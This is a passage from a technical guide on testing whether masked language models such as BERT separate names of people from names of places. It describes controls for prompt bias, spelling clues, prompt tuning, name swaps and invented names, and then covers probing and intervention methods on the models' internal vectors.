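All three prompts keep the full stop. The experimenter can adjust them on the other 50 names per profession and should report results for each prompt separately. To get a single score, Jiang and colleagues averaged the log probabilities over several prompts, which penalises any answer that is very improbable under one of them.

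The experimenter should also break down the results by how often each name appears with its profession in Wikipedia. Splitting the 200 test names into three equal bands puts about 67 in each, enough to see a large difference. If accuracy is high in the top band and near 25% in the bottom one, the model separates professions for names that often appear with them, and the failures are probably due to missing information. If accuracy is near 25% even in the top band, the experimenter should check the templates and the list for problems before concluding that the model doesn't separate professions.

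## Checking whether the prompt or the spelling of a name gives the answer

A model can pass the tests for categories and professions without having learned anything about the people and places named in them. The template may lead to the right answer whatever the name is, and a name like "Tantallon Castle" contains the answer. If a program tuned the prompt on example facts, the model may be repeating patterns from those examples. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers found all of these problems in LAMA scores, and their controls also work for a test of names.

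### Hide the name

The first control is the prompt-only distribution, the baseline used in the corrected scores. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, used it to measure how much BERT-large's answers depend on the subject of each fact.

A second test set, WIKI-UNI, has the same 41 relations as LAMA, but every answer to a relation appears equally often. The five most common answers cover 48% of a relation's facts on average in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT's predictions changed little. Its five most frequent predictions made up 58% of its answers on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI. Its P@1 fell from 30.36% to 16.47%.

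Cao and colleagues then compared how often BERT gave each answer on WIKI-UNI with the probability it gave that answer when they hid the subject. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations, whether the prompts were written by hand, mined from Wikipedia or found by a search program. They concluded that BERT's answers depend mostly on the prompt, and that the subject has only a moderate influence.

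The correlation describes a relation as a whole, so it doesn't show that the subject has no effect on individual answers. Always giving the same answer scores 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, and BERT scored about ten times that. Where the correlation was low, this was mainly because the subject steered BERT towards a particular type of answer, which is the effect that comparing people with places is meant to test.

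Hiding the subject also showed why some prompts score better than others. The last column of this table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence (zero when the two match) between the prompt-only distribution and the actual distribution of answers in LAMA.

| Relation | Prompt | P@1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | [X] is [MASK] citizen | 0.00 | 24.67 |
| Citizenship | [X] returned to [MASK] | 43.58 | 6.32 |
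| Place of work | [X] used to work in [MASK] | 11.01 | 19.07 |
| Place of work | [X] was born in [MASK] | 40.25 | 2.21 |
| Kind of thing | [X] is a [MASK] | 30.15 | 22.98 |
| Kind of thing | [X] is a small [MASK] | 52.60 | 13.98 |

For finding where people worked, a prompt asking where they were born scored almost four times as high as the prompt about work, because the answers it most often produces happen to match LAMA's. Part of the gain for citizenship probably comes from replacing an ungrammatical prompt with a normal sentence. The last pair matters most for a test of categories. The word "small" raised the score by 22 points, although it gives no information about what [X] is. An experimenter who tried both wordings and kept the better one would have overestimated how well BERT sorts things into categories.

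*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) shows that a template can bias a model towards one answer so strongly that the name doesn't change it. BERT-base had to complete "[X] is affiliated with the [MASK] religion", choosing only among religions. With the name hidden, "Christian" had a probability of about 90%, and BERT still answered "Christian" when the name was "Albanians". The researchers then subtracted the vector at the blank in the hidden-name prompt from the vector at the blank in the full prompt, which has nearly the same effect as dividing each word's probability by its probability without the name. This changed BERT's answer to "Muslim", the answer in LAMA.

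The same control works for prompts that aren't ordinary sentences. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) hides the name in both handwritten prompts and prompts found by search programs.

### Leave out worked examples

Many prompts to language models start with solved examples, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before asking about someone else. Cao and colleagues put ten such examples before each LAMA prompt, none containing the right answer, and P@1 rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. They wanted to know whether the examples helped BERT find the fact or only showed it what type of answer to give.

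To separate the two, they defined each relation's answer type as the narrowest class in Wikidata's hierarchy that covers more than 80% of the answers, such as "city" for birthplaces. They then ranked the right answer only against other words of its type. Adding the examples improved this rank for 33% of the prompts, worsened it for 31% and left it unchanged for 35%. The average of one divided by the rank, which is 1 when the right answer always comes first, rose only from 0.491 to 0.494.

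Nearly all the benefit therefore came from getting the type of answer right. For citizenship, P@1 rose by 43 points, and every answer that changed from wrong to right also changed type. For occupation, where most of BERT's answers already had the right type, P@1 rose by only 1.4 points.

Worked examples are unsuitable for a test of categories. After "Paris is a city. Merkel is a person.", the model has been given the labels and only has to choose between them, so a good result is weaker evidence of what it would predict without the examples. Examples would do less harm in a test of professions, but scoring against a closed list of professions already limits the answers to the right type.

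### Remove clues in the name

Hiding the name removes both its spelling and everything the model has learned about the person or place, so it can't separate their effects. *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) shows why this matters, using four French actors and the template "The native language of [X] is [MASK]."

| Actor | BERT-base's answer |
|---|---|
| Jean Marais | French |
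| Daniel Ceccaldi | Italian |
| Orane Demazis | Albanian |
| Kad Merad | Kurdish |

BERT got only Jean Marais right, and "Jean" is a typical French name. Its other answers look like guesses from the sound or spelling of the names. If most French actors had names like Jean Marais, BERT could score high on a test of native languages by guessing the same way.

Poerner and colleagues used two filters to remove facts from LAMA that could be guessed from the subject's name. The first deletes a fact if the answer is part of the name, as in "Apple Watch is produced by Apple". It removed 81% of the facts about manufacturers. It also removed 39% of the facts in the "instance of" relation, which gives the kind of thing the subject is, because many names include the answer, as Tantallon Castle does.

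The second filter is for people's names. It splits a name into its parts and asks BERT about each one separately:

"[X] is a common name in the following language: [MASK]."

If the right answer is among BERT's top three for either "Jean" or "Marais", the filter deletes the fact. For birthplaces and nationalities, the prompt asks for a city or country instead. The filters removed 58% of the facts about native languages and 56% of those about nationality.

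BERT's average P@1 was 5 to 10 points lower on the remaining facts, which shows that the easier facts had raised the average. BERT didn't necessarily guess every fact that the filters removed. It may have learned from Wikipedia that Jean Marais was French, and the filter would still delete that fact. But the part of the score that came from the easier facts can't count as evidence of what BERT knows about individuals.

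Poerner and colleagues also removed the spelling of names from BERT's input. Their variant, E-BERT, replaces the word pieces of a name with a single vector for the Wikipedia page about that person or thing. A separate program learns these vectors from the text and links around mentions of each page, and a simple conversion puts them into a form BERT can use, without changing BERT itself. E-BERT answered "French" for all four actors, so the template can produce the right answer when the information is present. BERT's mistakes must therefore come from what it has learned, or failed to learn, about those names.

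When the task is to tell people from places, the first filter removes names that contain a word from the category lists. Using only one-word names, as in the earlier design, excludes Kansas City but not Newcastle or Iceland. Subtler clues, such as the ending "-burg", need another check. The experimenter can train a simple classifier on the names set aside for adjusting templates, using only their word pieces and last few letters, and measure how well it sorts the test names. If it does much better than chance, spelling alone can explain that much of the model's score.

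### Run tuned prompts on an untrained model

Searching for the best prompt adds another way to get the right answer without knowledge. AutoPrompt, the program that Shin and colleagues built, finds the words of a prompt automatically:

1. It writes the subject, then five or seven [MASK] tokens as placeholders, then the blank.
2. For one placeholder, it calculates how the probability of the right answers would respond to a small change in the vector there. This is the gradient.
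3. It multiplies the gradient by the vector of every word in the vocabulary, which gives a quick estimate of how much each word would help in that position.
4. It tries the most promising words on more example facts, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

AutoPrompt uses up to 1,000 example facts per relation, none of them in LAMA. To stop it from writing answers into the prompt, Shin and colleagues banned proper nouns and any word that is an answer in the examples. The prompts are rarely readable. For the position someone plays in a team, it produced "[X] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [MASK]". AutoPrompt's prompts raised BERT-base's average P@1 on LAMA from 31.1% to 43.3%.

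OptiPrompt, the vector-tuning method of Zhong and colleagues, puts several vectors of 768 numbers between the subject and the blank and adjusts them directly to make the right answers to the example facts more probable. BERT's own weights stay fixed. The vectors work best if they start from the words of a handwritten prompt. OptiPrompt scored 48.6%, against 42.2% for AutoPrompt in the same comparison.

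Those gains look like facts that handwritten prompts had missed, but Zhong and colleagues doubted it. Learning that Dante was born in Florence should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born, yet the example facts turned out to contain usable patterns. They showed this with a word-count classifier that has never read any ordinary text. For a relation *r* and a name made of the word pieces w₁, w₂ and so on, it gives each possible answer *o* the score

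score(o) = P(o | r) × P(o | w₁) × P(o | w₂) × …

and picks the highest. The first factor is how common the answer is in the example facts, and the others come from how often it goes with each piece of the name. The classifier got 24.6% of LAMA right, while always giving the most common answer in the examples got 17.3%. It had learned, for instance, that a subject with "football" in its name is usually a member of FIFA.

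The next control was the network with random weights that scored 14.3% on occupation. Because it has learned nothing from text, any right answer must come from the example facts. Across all relations, OptiPrompt still got about 20% right, mostly by making the network give the most common answer every time. For continents, that answer was Antarctica, which is correct for 72% of the test facts.

AutoPrompt got 0% accuracy from the untrained network, because choosing whole words gives it much less freedom than adjusting numbers. But its prompts can still give away the answer. For six relations, including occupation, they made the trained BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. AutoPrompt could not use answers as prompt words, but words such as "explorers" and "consecrated" were enough to make BERT answer "bishop" for everyone.

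Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact counts as easy if the word-count classifier gets it right, or if BERT does when either all its weights or only its word vectors are reset before training on the example facts. All other facts count as hard.

| Prompt | All 34,039 facts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
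| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt's 11-point lead over handwritten prompts shrinks to 2.4 points on the hard facts. OptiPrompt still leads handwritten prompts by 8.7 points on those facts, so it probably finds some that the other prompts miss. Zhong and colleagues caution that some hard facts may still be guessable in ways their three models didn't detect.

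The occupation scores from the test of professions are very different from the scores for kinds of thing. The last column gives results for a network whose weights start out random and are all trained on the example facts.

| Relation | Handwritten prompt | OptiPrompt on BERT | OptiPrompt on untrained network | Untrained network after training on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | 36.7 | 64.9 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
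| Occupation | 0.6 | 35.7 | 14.3 | 26.4 |

For kinds of thing, unlike occupations, the examples explain very little of BERT's score. This is encouraging for tests of coarse categories, but a trained BERT can copy "castle" from the name "Tantallon Castle", which is much harder for a network that starts without useful word vectors.

Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by subtracting the hidden-name vector. Their scores for BERT-base are higher than those above because they allowed only answers of the right type.

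| Prompt | LAMA | LAMA, corrected | WIKI-UNI | WIKI-UNI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 37.1 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9 | 33.4 | 20.6 | 24.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.7 | 34.1 | 23.1 | 25.7 |

The correction cut OptiPrompt's lead over the handwritten prompts on LAMA from more than 12 points to less than two. On WIKI-UNI, where favourite answers don't help, it raised every score by 2.6 to 4.2 points. The correction had the same effect on Llama 2, a next-word model with 7 billion parameters, so larger models need it too. Llama 2's score with handwritten prompts fell from 51.9% to 48.4% on LAMA and rose from 27.5% to 31.9% on WIKI-UNI.

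Two or three handwritten templates aren't trained on examples, as OptiPrompt's prompts are. But picking the best of 50 templates is a small search, which is one reason to do it on names kept out of the final test. The experimenter should also run the whole procedure on several copies of the model with random weights. These copies should score at chance on the final names. If they don't, there is probably a mistake in the scoring, or some of the names used to choose templates are also in the final test.

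### Swap the names

If a model treats names by category, replacing one person's name with another's should leave the same category words among its top predictions, while replacing it with a city's name should change them. This test also shows whether a result depends on a few unusual names.

The names of famous people cause the clearest irregularities. Shwartz and colleagues gave next-word models a first name and checked whether they continued with the surname of a well-known person. After "Donald" alone, the largest GPT-2 model gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8%. After an opening that introduces Donald as the speaker's best friend, the probability was still 34.1%, although such a speaker is unlikely to mean Donald Trump.

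The effect depended on the training text. GPT-2, which learned from web pages, completed the names of people in the news more often than those of historical figures. Transformer-XL, which learned from Wikipedia, did the opposite, completing the names of historical figures 42% of the time and those of people in the news 15% of the time, on average. The experiment didn't include BERT, but much of BERT's training text also came from Wikipedia, so it may also complete historical names more often.

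Shwartz and colleagues also wrote 26 short question-and-answer texts with two people in each, and counted how often a model's answer changed when the two names were swapped. For RoBERTa-large tuned to answer questions, the answer changed in 9.8% of cases on average and in 34.6% of cases involving the name Hillary. The model scored 94.4 on the standard benchmark, so the problem was not visible from that score.

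*What's in a Name?* found similar instability with company names, which are closer to the organisations in a test of coarse categories. It tested a BERT tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, replacing the company in both sentences with others from the Fortune 500. F1 ranged from 79.9 with the least favourable names to 90.0 with the most. How often a company appeared in the tuning data did not explain the difference, as "Goldman", with four sentence pairs, did better than "Microsoft", with more than 30. SpanBERT, a version of BERT trained to restore longer stretches of text, was no more stable.

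*A Primer in BERTology* (2020) interprets this brittleness as a sign that BERT forms no general idea of a named entity, although trained probes can detect entity types in its vectors. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the models in these experiments had all been fine-tuned on a task, which may have taught them to rely on particular names. A task such as matching pronouns to people also requires much more than knowing the category. A swap test at the blank of a model that has not been fine-tuned addresses the question directly.

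For that test, the experimenter can compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's predictions for two names in the same category, such as Merkel and Thatcher, and for two names in different categories, such as Merkel and Munich. The average over many pairs should be clearly larger when the categories differ. If it isn't, a good score from the word lists may depend on only a small part of the predictions.

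The names should also come from several parts of the world. *Entity-Switched Datasets* (2020) replaced the names in labelled articles with names typical of different countries. BERT found American, Russian, Indian and Mexican names more reliably than the original ones, but did worst on names from Ethiopia, Nigeria and the Philippines. A model that can tell that Merkel is a person and Munich is a place may do less well with people and places that its training text seldom mentions.

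### Invent names

A model has no facts to recall about an invented name, so its predictions must come from the name's spelling or the prompt. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) used invented people to separate remembered facts from shortcuts in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They put the names into several wordings of the same question and counted an answer as confident if it ranked in the top three predictions for at least five wordings.

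GPT-2 XL alone made 8,352 confident predictions about invented people. Agreement between several templates therefore does not prove that a model has learned about the person, because a clue in the name is present in every template.

Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right and that other researchers had used to study where models store facts. They judged that the model probably relied on clues in the name or the prompt for 510 of these, and that 365 were about subjects too obscure for it to have memorised. They acknowledge that their filters miss some cases, and they found signs of guessing from the names of things other than people, for which they had no filter. Experimenters can test for such guessing by inventing names, which is as easy for places and organisations as for people.

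Good invented names are hard to tell from real ones. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of invented terms and entities, has people rate whether each name sounds complete and specific. By its ratings, "European Youth Climbing" is a believable name for a sports event, "European Rythm" looks like an error, and "War in Europe" is too general to be a name. For a test that compares names of people and places, the experimenter can change a syllable in each real name, keep the number of word pieces the same, and check that Wikipedia has no entry for the result.

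Suppose the model puts 45 of 50 real places in the right category. If it does the same for 43 of 50 invented ones, spelling is enough to explain the result. If it does so for only 20, the model has probably learned something about the real names. With 50 names in each group, a gap of fewer than about ten could be chance. Equal scores show only that the model could have relied on spelling for the real names, not that it did.

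When given invented names, the model should not get any profession right more often than chance. A useful extra control, similar to one that Wang and Song used, is to join one singer's first name to another's surname. If the model still predicts "singer", one half of the name suggests the profession, as "Elvis" would.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of commercial models, sets a stricter standard for showing that a model recognises a particular person or project. It asks 36 models an open question about the subject and counts a model as recognising it only if the answer gives a specific, true fact that nobody could guess from the question. Picking the right profession out of four is much weaker evidence. Fill-in-the-blank prompts can only show recognition when the results are combined over many names.

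### When guessing from the name counts

Poerner and colleagues accept that the ability to infer things from names is useful. A reader who has never heard of Tantallon Castle is right to think that it's a castle. A program that labels names in news articles needs this ability because many of the names will be new to it.

Whether a model's use of spelling counts against a result depends on the claim. If BERT groups invented place names with real ones, that supports the claim that it separates names of people from names of places, but not the claim that it has learned that Munich is a city. Claims about individuals fail where a name is misleading, as with Daniel Ceccaldi, and a test made up of typical names would not reveal these failures.

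### Checklist

| Control | Result that supports the model | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the name | Names get the right words even in categories that the prompt alone doesn't favour | The template supplies the answer; use corrected scores or another template |
| Remove names that contain a category word | The score barely changes | The model was partly copying from the name |
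| Sort the names by spelling alone | Close to chance | Spelling could account for that much of the score; choose less revealing names |
| Use a model with random weights | Chance | The scoring or the choice of templates has a fault |
| Swap names | Predictions differ more between categories than within them | Individual names matter more than categories |
| Invent names | Fewer right than for real names, by ten or more out of 50 | Spelling or the prompt is enough to explain the result |

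The score for invented names, in the last row, should be compared with the score for real names. If the model does well on both, the experimenter can conclude that it recognises what a person's or a place's name looks like. If it does well only on real names, it has learned something about those particular names, which is the desired result for professions. If it does poorly on both, the controls can't make the test informative, and the templates and word lists are the first things to check.

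## Comparing predicted words with what is stored inside the model

All the tests so far evaluate BERT by the words it predicts at a blank. BERT computes those words from the vector at the blank, not from the vector of the name. It may therefore store a difference between two names that does not show up in its predictions for a given prompt.

### From the name to the blank

In "Merkel is a [MASK].", the vector at the blank starts out as the [MASK] token's vector, which is the same whatever name the sentence contains. Each of BERT's 12 layers then updates the vectors in two steps. In the attention step, each position takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. Whatever BERT has learned about Merkel can therefore reach the blank only through attention. After layer 12, BERT calculates the word scores from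 the blank's vector alone, so it doesn't use the final vector for "Merkel".

Information about a name can get lost on the way. The words "is a" may help to bring into the blank's vector the fact that Merkel is a person, but leave her profession behind. It can also get lost afterwards, when the experimenter scores only the words on a list. If the blank's vector is *h₁* for one name and *h₂* for another, the score of a word *w* differs between the two names by

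s₁(w) − s₂(w) = (h₁ − h₂) · e(w)

A word *w* gets the same score for two names whenever the difference between the blank's vectors for those names is at right angles to the word's own vector *e(w)*. The blank's vectors can therefore be far apart while "city", "person" and every other listed word get the same scores. The full distribution would normally reveal the difference, since 30,000 scores computed from 768 numbers are usually enough to recover those numbers. This is a good reason to report the Jensen-Shannon divergence alongside the list scores.

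Two names can also get the same predicted words for different reasons. BERT might predict "man" for a famous composer because of what it learned from Wikipedia, and for an invented name because of the name's ending or because the template makes "man" likely.

### Reading the blank at each layer

Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, examined how the model's guess for a hidden word changes from layer to layer. They hid each of the 55,590 words in a collection of web reviews, one at a time. They then took the blank's vector from every layer of uncased BERT-base and fed it into the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into word probabilities. For "they fixed my [MASK] doors", where the missing word was "garage", the top guesses were "own", "new" and "prison" at layer 3 and "car", "garage" and "front"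 at layer 12.

The expected layer for each type of word is the average layer number, weighted by how much accuracy each layer adds. Over all words, it was 3.68 for predicting the right part of speech and 5.22 for predicting the exact word. Proper nouns came latest on both measures, at 6.68 and 8.05, compared with 3.98 and 7.53 for common nouns. BERT apparently needs more of its layers to predict that a gap should hold a name than to predict that it should hold a common noun.

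Aoyama and Schneider point out that training optimises only the last layer for predicting words, so a poor guess at layer 4 may mean that the information is present in a form the output step can't use. Because they hid the names themselves, their results also don't show at which layer a visible name starts to affect a blank beside it. An experimenter could find this out by running the same method on "[X] is a [MASK]." and calculating the corrected log-odds at every layer.

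### A trained probe against a cloze query

A trained probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a property of a name, such as whether it refers to a person or a place, directly from the name's vector inside the model.

In *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared a probe with a cloze query on CoNLL03, the news collection that Davody and colleagues used. The probe took the average vector of a word's pieces and classified the word as one of four types of name or as outside any name. The query repeated the sentence and added "The word … in the previous sentence is labelled as [MASK]". Its prediction was whichever of "location", "person", "organization" and "miscellaneous" had the highest probability. Scores are percentages.

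| Model | Query precision | Query recall | Query F1 | Probe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 7 | 100 | 14 | 96 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 100 | 6 | 96 |
| GPT-2 | 4 | 42 | 8 | 48 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models hold knowledge that doesn't reach their output. That is probably true, but their query makes the gap look larger than it is. It couldn't mark a word as not being a name, which probably explains its very low precision. It also relied on the bare labels, which Davody and colleagues had found to work poorly. BERT scored 60% on the same collection with everyday category words and a separate tagger to find the names, which closes more than half of the 82-point gap for BERT-base. The probe could also learn the collection's conventions from labelled articles, which the query didn't have.

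Zhao and colleagues also compared calibration, meaning how closely a method's confidence matches its accuracy. Probes were better calibrated than queries, but they tested this only on a task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. BERT's queries scored 50% and 53% on that task, about the same as guessing, while its probes scored 65%. The result therefore doesn't show that a probe's 90% confidence in "person" is more reliable than a cloze prompt's.

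### When the probe learns the task

A probe can learn the answer in training even if the model doesn't store it. A vector in BERT-base has 768 numbers, so a linear probe can almost always separate 100 names perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. A perfect score on the training names is therefore not evidence that the model stores the information.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed the standard check for whether a probe is reading information stored in the model or learning the labels itself. In a control task, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. Nothing in BERT's own training could have produced these labels, so the probe has to learn them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 96% on real labels and 90% on random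 ones has a selectivity of six points, so much of its success could be memorisation.

The control task, which gives each name a random label, matters most when the same names occur in training and testing, as they do in news articles. If the probe trains on 50 people and 50 places and the test uses other names, memorising the random labels doesn't help, and the probe scores about 50% on the control task. It could still sort the new names by their spelling.

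Control tasks also have a flaw. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes were substantially less accurate on random labels when they used vectors from a network with random weights instead of BERT's. BERT's vectors therefore help a probe learn even meaningless labels, perhaps because they make words easy to tell apart. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead measures how much information it takes to transmit the labels together with the probe. The easier a property is to extract, the less information this takes. Unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require tuning the probe's settings.

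The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark in training. It adds a second control, the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two groups the probe separates. For names, this is a classifier that uses only spelling. The paper also notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property can't be read off linearly at that point in the network.

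Schouten, Bloem and Vossen (2022), in *Probing the representations of named entities in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained probes to recognise names in CoNLL03 from each layer of DistilBERT, a 40% smaller version of BERT, and used an untrained network as their baseline. The probes' F1 scores were above about 65% at every layer of the pretrained model and below about 20% in the untrained one. Most of the probes' success must therefore come from pretraining.

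An experimenter can find out why a cloze test failed by training one probe on the name's vector and another on the blank's. If the first probe sorts new names correctly and the second doesn't, the category isn't reaching the blank with that template. If both succeed but the scores from the word lists are poor, the lists probably lack the right words.

### Whether mentions of one entity lie together

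Another approach measures distances between vectors without training a classifier. Sakata, Yokoi and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Locality of Entity Embeddings in Masked Language Models*, asked whether BERT's vectors for one person or place form a group of their own. According to a Japanese version of the paper, they took last-layer vectors from uncased BERT-base for 280 people and 87 places in sentences that link to Wikipedia, with at least ten mentions of each, and averaged each entity's vectors to find its centre. An entity counts as fully separate if all its mentions are closer to its own centre than to any other.

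When each name was always written the same way, 83% of entities were fully separate, compared with 69% when the wording varied, as with "Obama" and "Barack H. Obama". Only 29% of ordinary words were fully separate, although they too are always spelled the same way, so identical spelling can't fully explain the separation.

Some mistakes were between entities of the same category. San Clemente was confused with San Diego, and the band The Breeders with The Irish Rovers. When a person's mention landed nearest to the wrong centre, that centre belonged to another person about half the time, compared with 3% by chance. For mentions of places, the wrong centre belonged to another place 12% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Other mistakes crossed categories, as when "Stone", for the actor Stone Phillips, landed near the common noun "stone".

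When BERT completes a cloze prompt with "city" for both San Diego and San Clemente, its prediction doesn't show how well it tells the two apart. These clusters do, but the researchers caution that their test measures only what the model has stored, not whether it uses that information to predict words.

In their later study, *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found that random vectors score almost perfectly on this kind of test when they have many dimensions, so BERT's 768 may have inflated the 83%. They therefore reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions and tested five next-word models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. They measured how well the clusters of vectors matched the real entities, with 1 as a perfect match. The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names such as "Georgia" (the country or the US state), and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with several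 names. The match was closest about a fifth of the way up the network.

They also linked the clusters to predicted words by having Llama 2 complete prompts such as "[X] was founded in" with different names for the same organisation. The most common answer made up 71% of the completions on average for organisations whose names look alike, but 39% for those with very different names, whose vectors the model tends to mix up. This is only suggestive evidence that poor separation inside the model leads to inconsistent answers, because each group had just 20 organisations and the names also differed in familiarity.

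Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, regenerated whole multi-token names from the vectors of next-word models. This worked even for entities the models had not seen in training, so a vector can identify a name without containing any facts about the entity.

### Removing a distinction

Probes and clusters can't show whether BERT uses a distinction when it predicts a word. One way to test this is to remove the distinction from BERT's internal vectors and see whether the predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the last-layer vector at the blank in uncased BERT-base. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property of the hidden word from this vector, then removed the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this until a new classifier did no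 better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the resulting vector to BERT's output step.

Removing information about the hidden word's named-entity label, such as whether it belonged to a person's name, lowered BERT's accuracy at guessing the word from 57.7% to 48.4%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 56.9%, so BERT relies on the label information to fill blanks. A probe could also detect whether the word begins a phrase. Its accuracy was 85.5%, against 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one percentage point. A high probe score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses the information.

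Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran part of the experiment and found that the removal method does a lot of unintended damage. For two of three grammatical properties, it needed more than 700 removal steps in a space of 768 dimensions, and random removals on the same scale hurt BERT even more. They recommend a simpler method that removes one direction per class, based on the difference between the classes' average vectors. They did not retest named-entity labels because the data wasn't available. The original result for those labels is probably more reliable than the grammatical ones, since it involved only 95 directions and the random removals did little harm.

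The simpler method suits a test of people against places. If *d* is the average vector for people minus the average for places, the experimenter replaces each vector *h* with

h′ = h − ((h · d) / (d · d)) d

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *d*. Doing this to the blank's last-layer vector is nearly circular, because BERT computes the scores for "city" and "man" directly from that vector. It's more informative to change the name's vector in an earlier layer and let the remaining layers run. If "city" then loses its lead for Munich, and removing a random direction leaves that lead intact, BERT was using the distinction. None of the studies here ran this test.

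Schouten and colleagues changed the text instead, replacing the names in news articles. DistilBERT's average loss on hidden words (lower is better) was 4.95 when they swapped each name for a random other name, and 5.80 when they swapped it for random tokens. If the model relied on the particular names, we might expect misleading names to do more harm than random tokens. They concluded that the model identified entities, but they found no evidence that it used them to predict words. The loss comparison is only weak evidence that it didn't, because random tokens disrupt a sentence in other ways and many of the hidden words probably had little to do with any name. When they tuned the model to sort articles by topic, it did use the names. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 75.4% even when each replacement was of the same type as the original, so its vectors must hold more than the type.

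### Adding a type

An experimenter can also push the prediction towards a type. More than half of BERT's top predictions for prompts like "Philip Glass plays [MASK]" are words other than instruments, such as "football" or "Hamlet". Saeed and Papotti (2022), in *You Are My Type! Type Embeddings for Pre-trained Language Models*, corrected this without changing the prompt's wording. They took the vocabulary vectors of about ten words of the desired type, such as ten cities, and calculated the main direction these vectors share. The vocabulary entries closest to this direction were ".", "and" and "the", so it seems to carry grammar more than meaning. They subtracted a multiple of it from the [MASK] token's vector before the first layer, which leaves the type-related part more prominent.

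Averaged over the LAMA relations, this raised the P@1 of cased BERT-base from 22.3% to 29.1%. Writing the type into the prompt, as in "the year [MASK]", lowered it to 14.6%.

The most revealing test used the prompt "[X] (born [MASK])", which calls for a date. BERT's top answer was never the person's birthplace. Adding the vector for cities made the birthplace the top answer for 15.3% of 1,139 people, and also removing that vector's overlap with the vector for years raised this to 19.4%. The normal birthplace prompt, "[X] was born in [MASK]", scored 24.4%. BERT could therefore give most of the birthplaces it gets right even with a prompt that never produces them without the added vector, though it may have guessed some from the spelling of the name.

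The method gives limited evidence about names because the vector changes the type of word BERT predicts at the blank, and doesn't show how BERT stores the type of the entity beside it. The results also depend on the words used to build the vector. P@1 was 33.6% with the ten best-connected database entries of each type, and 23.5% with the ten least connected.

### Changing single neurons

A feed-forward network contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in a vector and adds something to that vector. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons that matter for a given fact in cased BERT-base. They raised each neuron's activation at the blank from zero to its normal level in small steps and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly for most wordings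 of the same fact.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" identifies about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting these to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none. Some of these neurons may therefore respond to the kind of question rather than to the individual person or place.

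In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven next-word models for neurons tied to a particular entity regardless of the question. They put 200 popular entities into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activity at the last token of the name. For each entity, they picked the neuron with the highest ratio of squared average activity to variation across prompts, after adjusting for each neuron's usual activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, 99% of these "entity cells" were in the first six of 28 layers.

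The researchers then multiplied the cell for Barack Obama by −3. The model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12 on a normalised scale, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The cells of 131 of the 200 entities passed this kind of test. In the reverse experiment, the researchers replaced the entity's name in the question with "X", gave "X" an average entity vector and switched on the entity's cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's cell. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may have inflated the result.

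Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell, which suggests that it responds to the person rather than to a particular string. But Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, so some cells may respond to the last word of a name. Such cells would not help tell a person from a place. In the other six models, the evidence that the cells affect recall was weaker.

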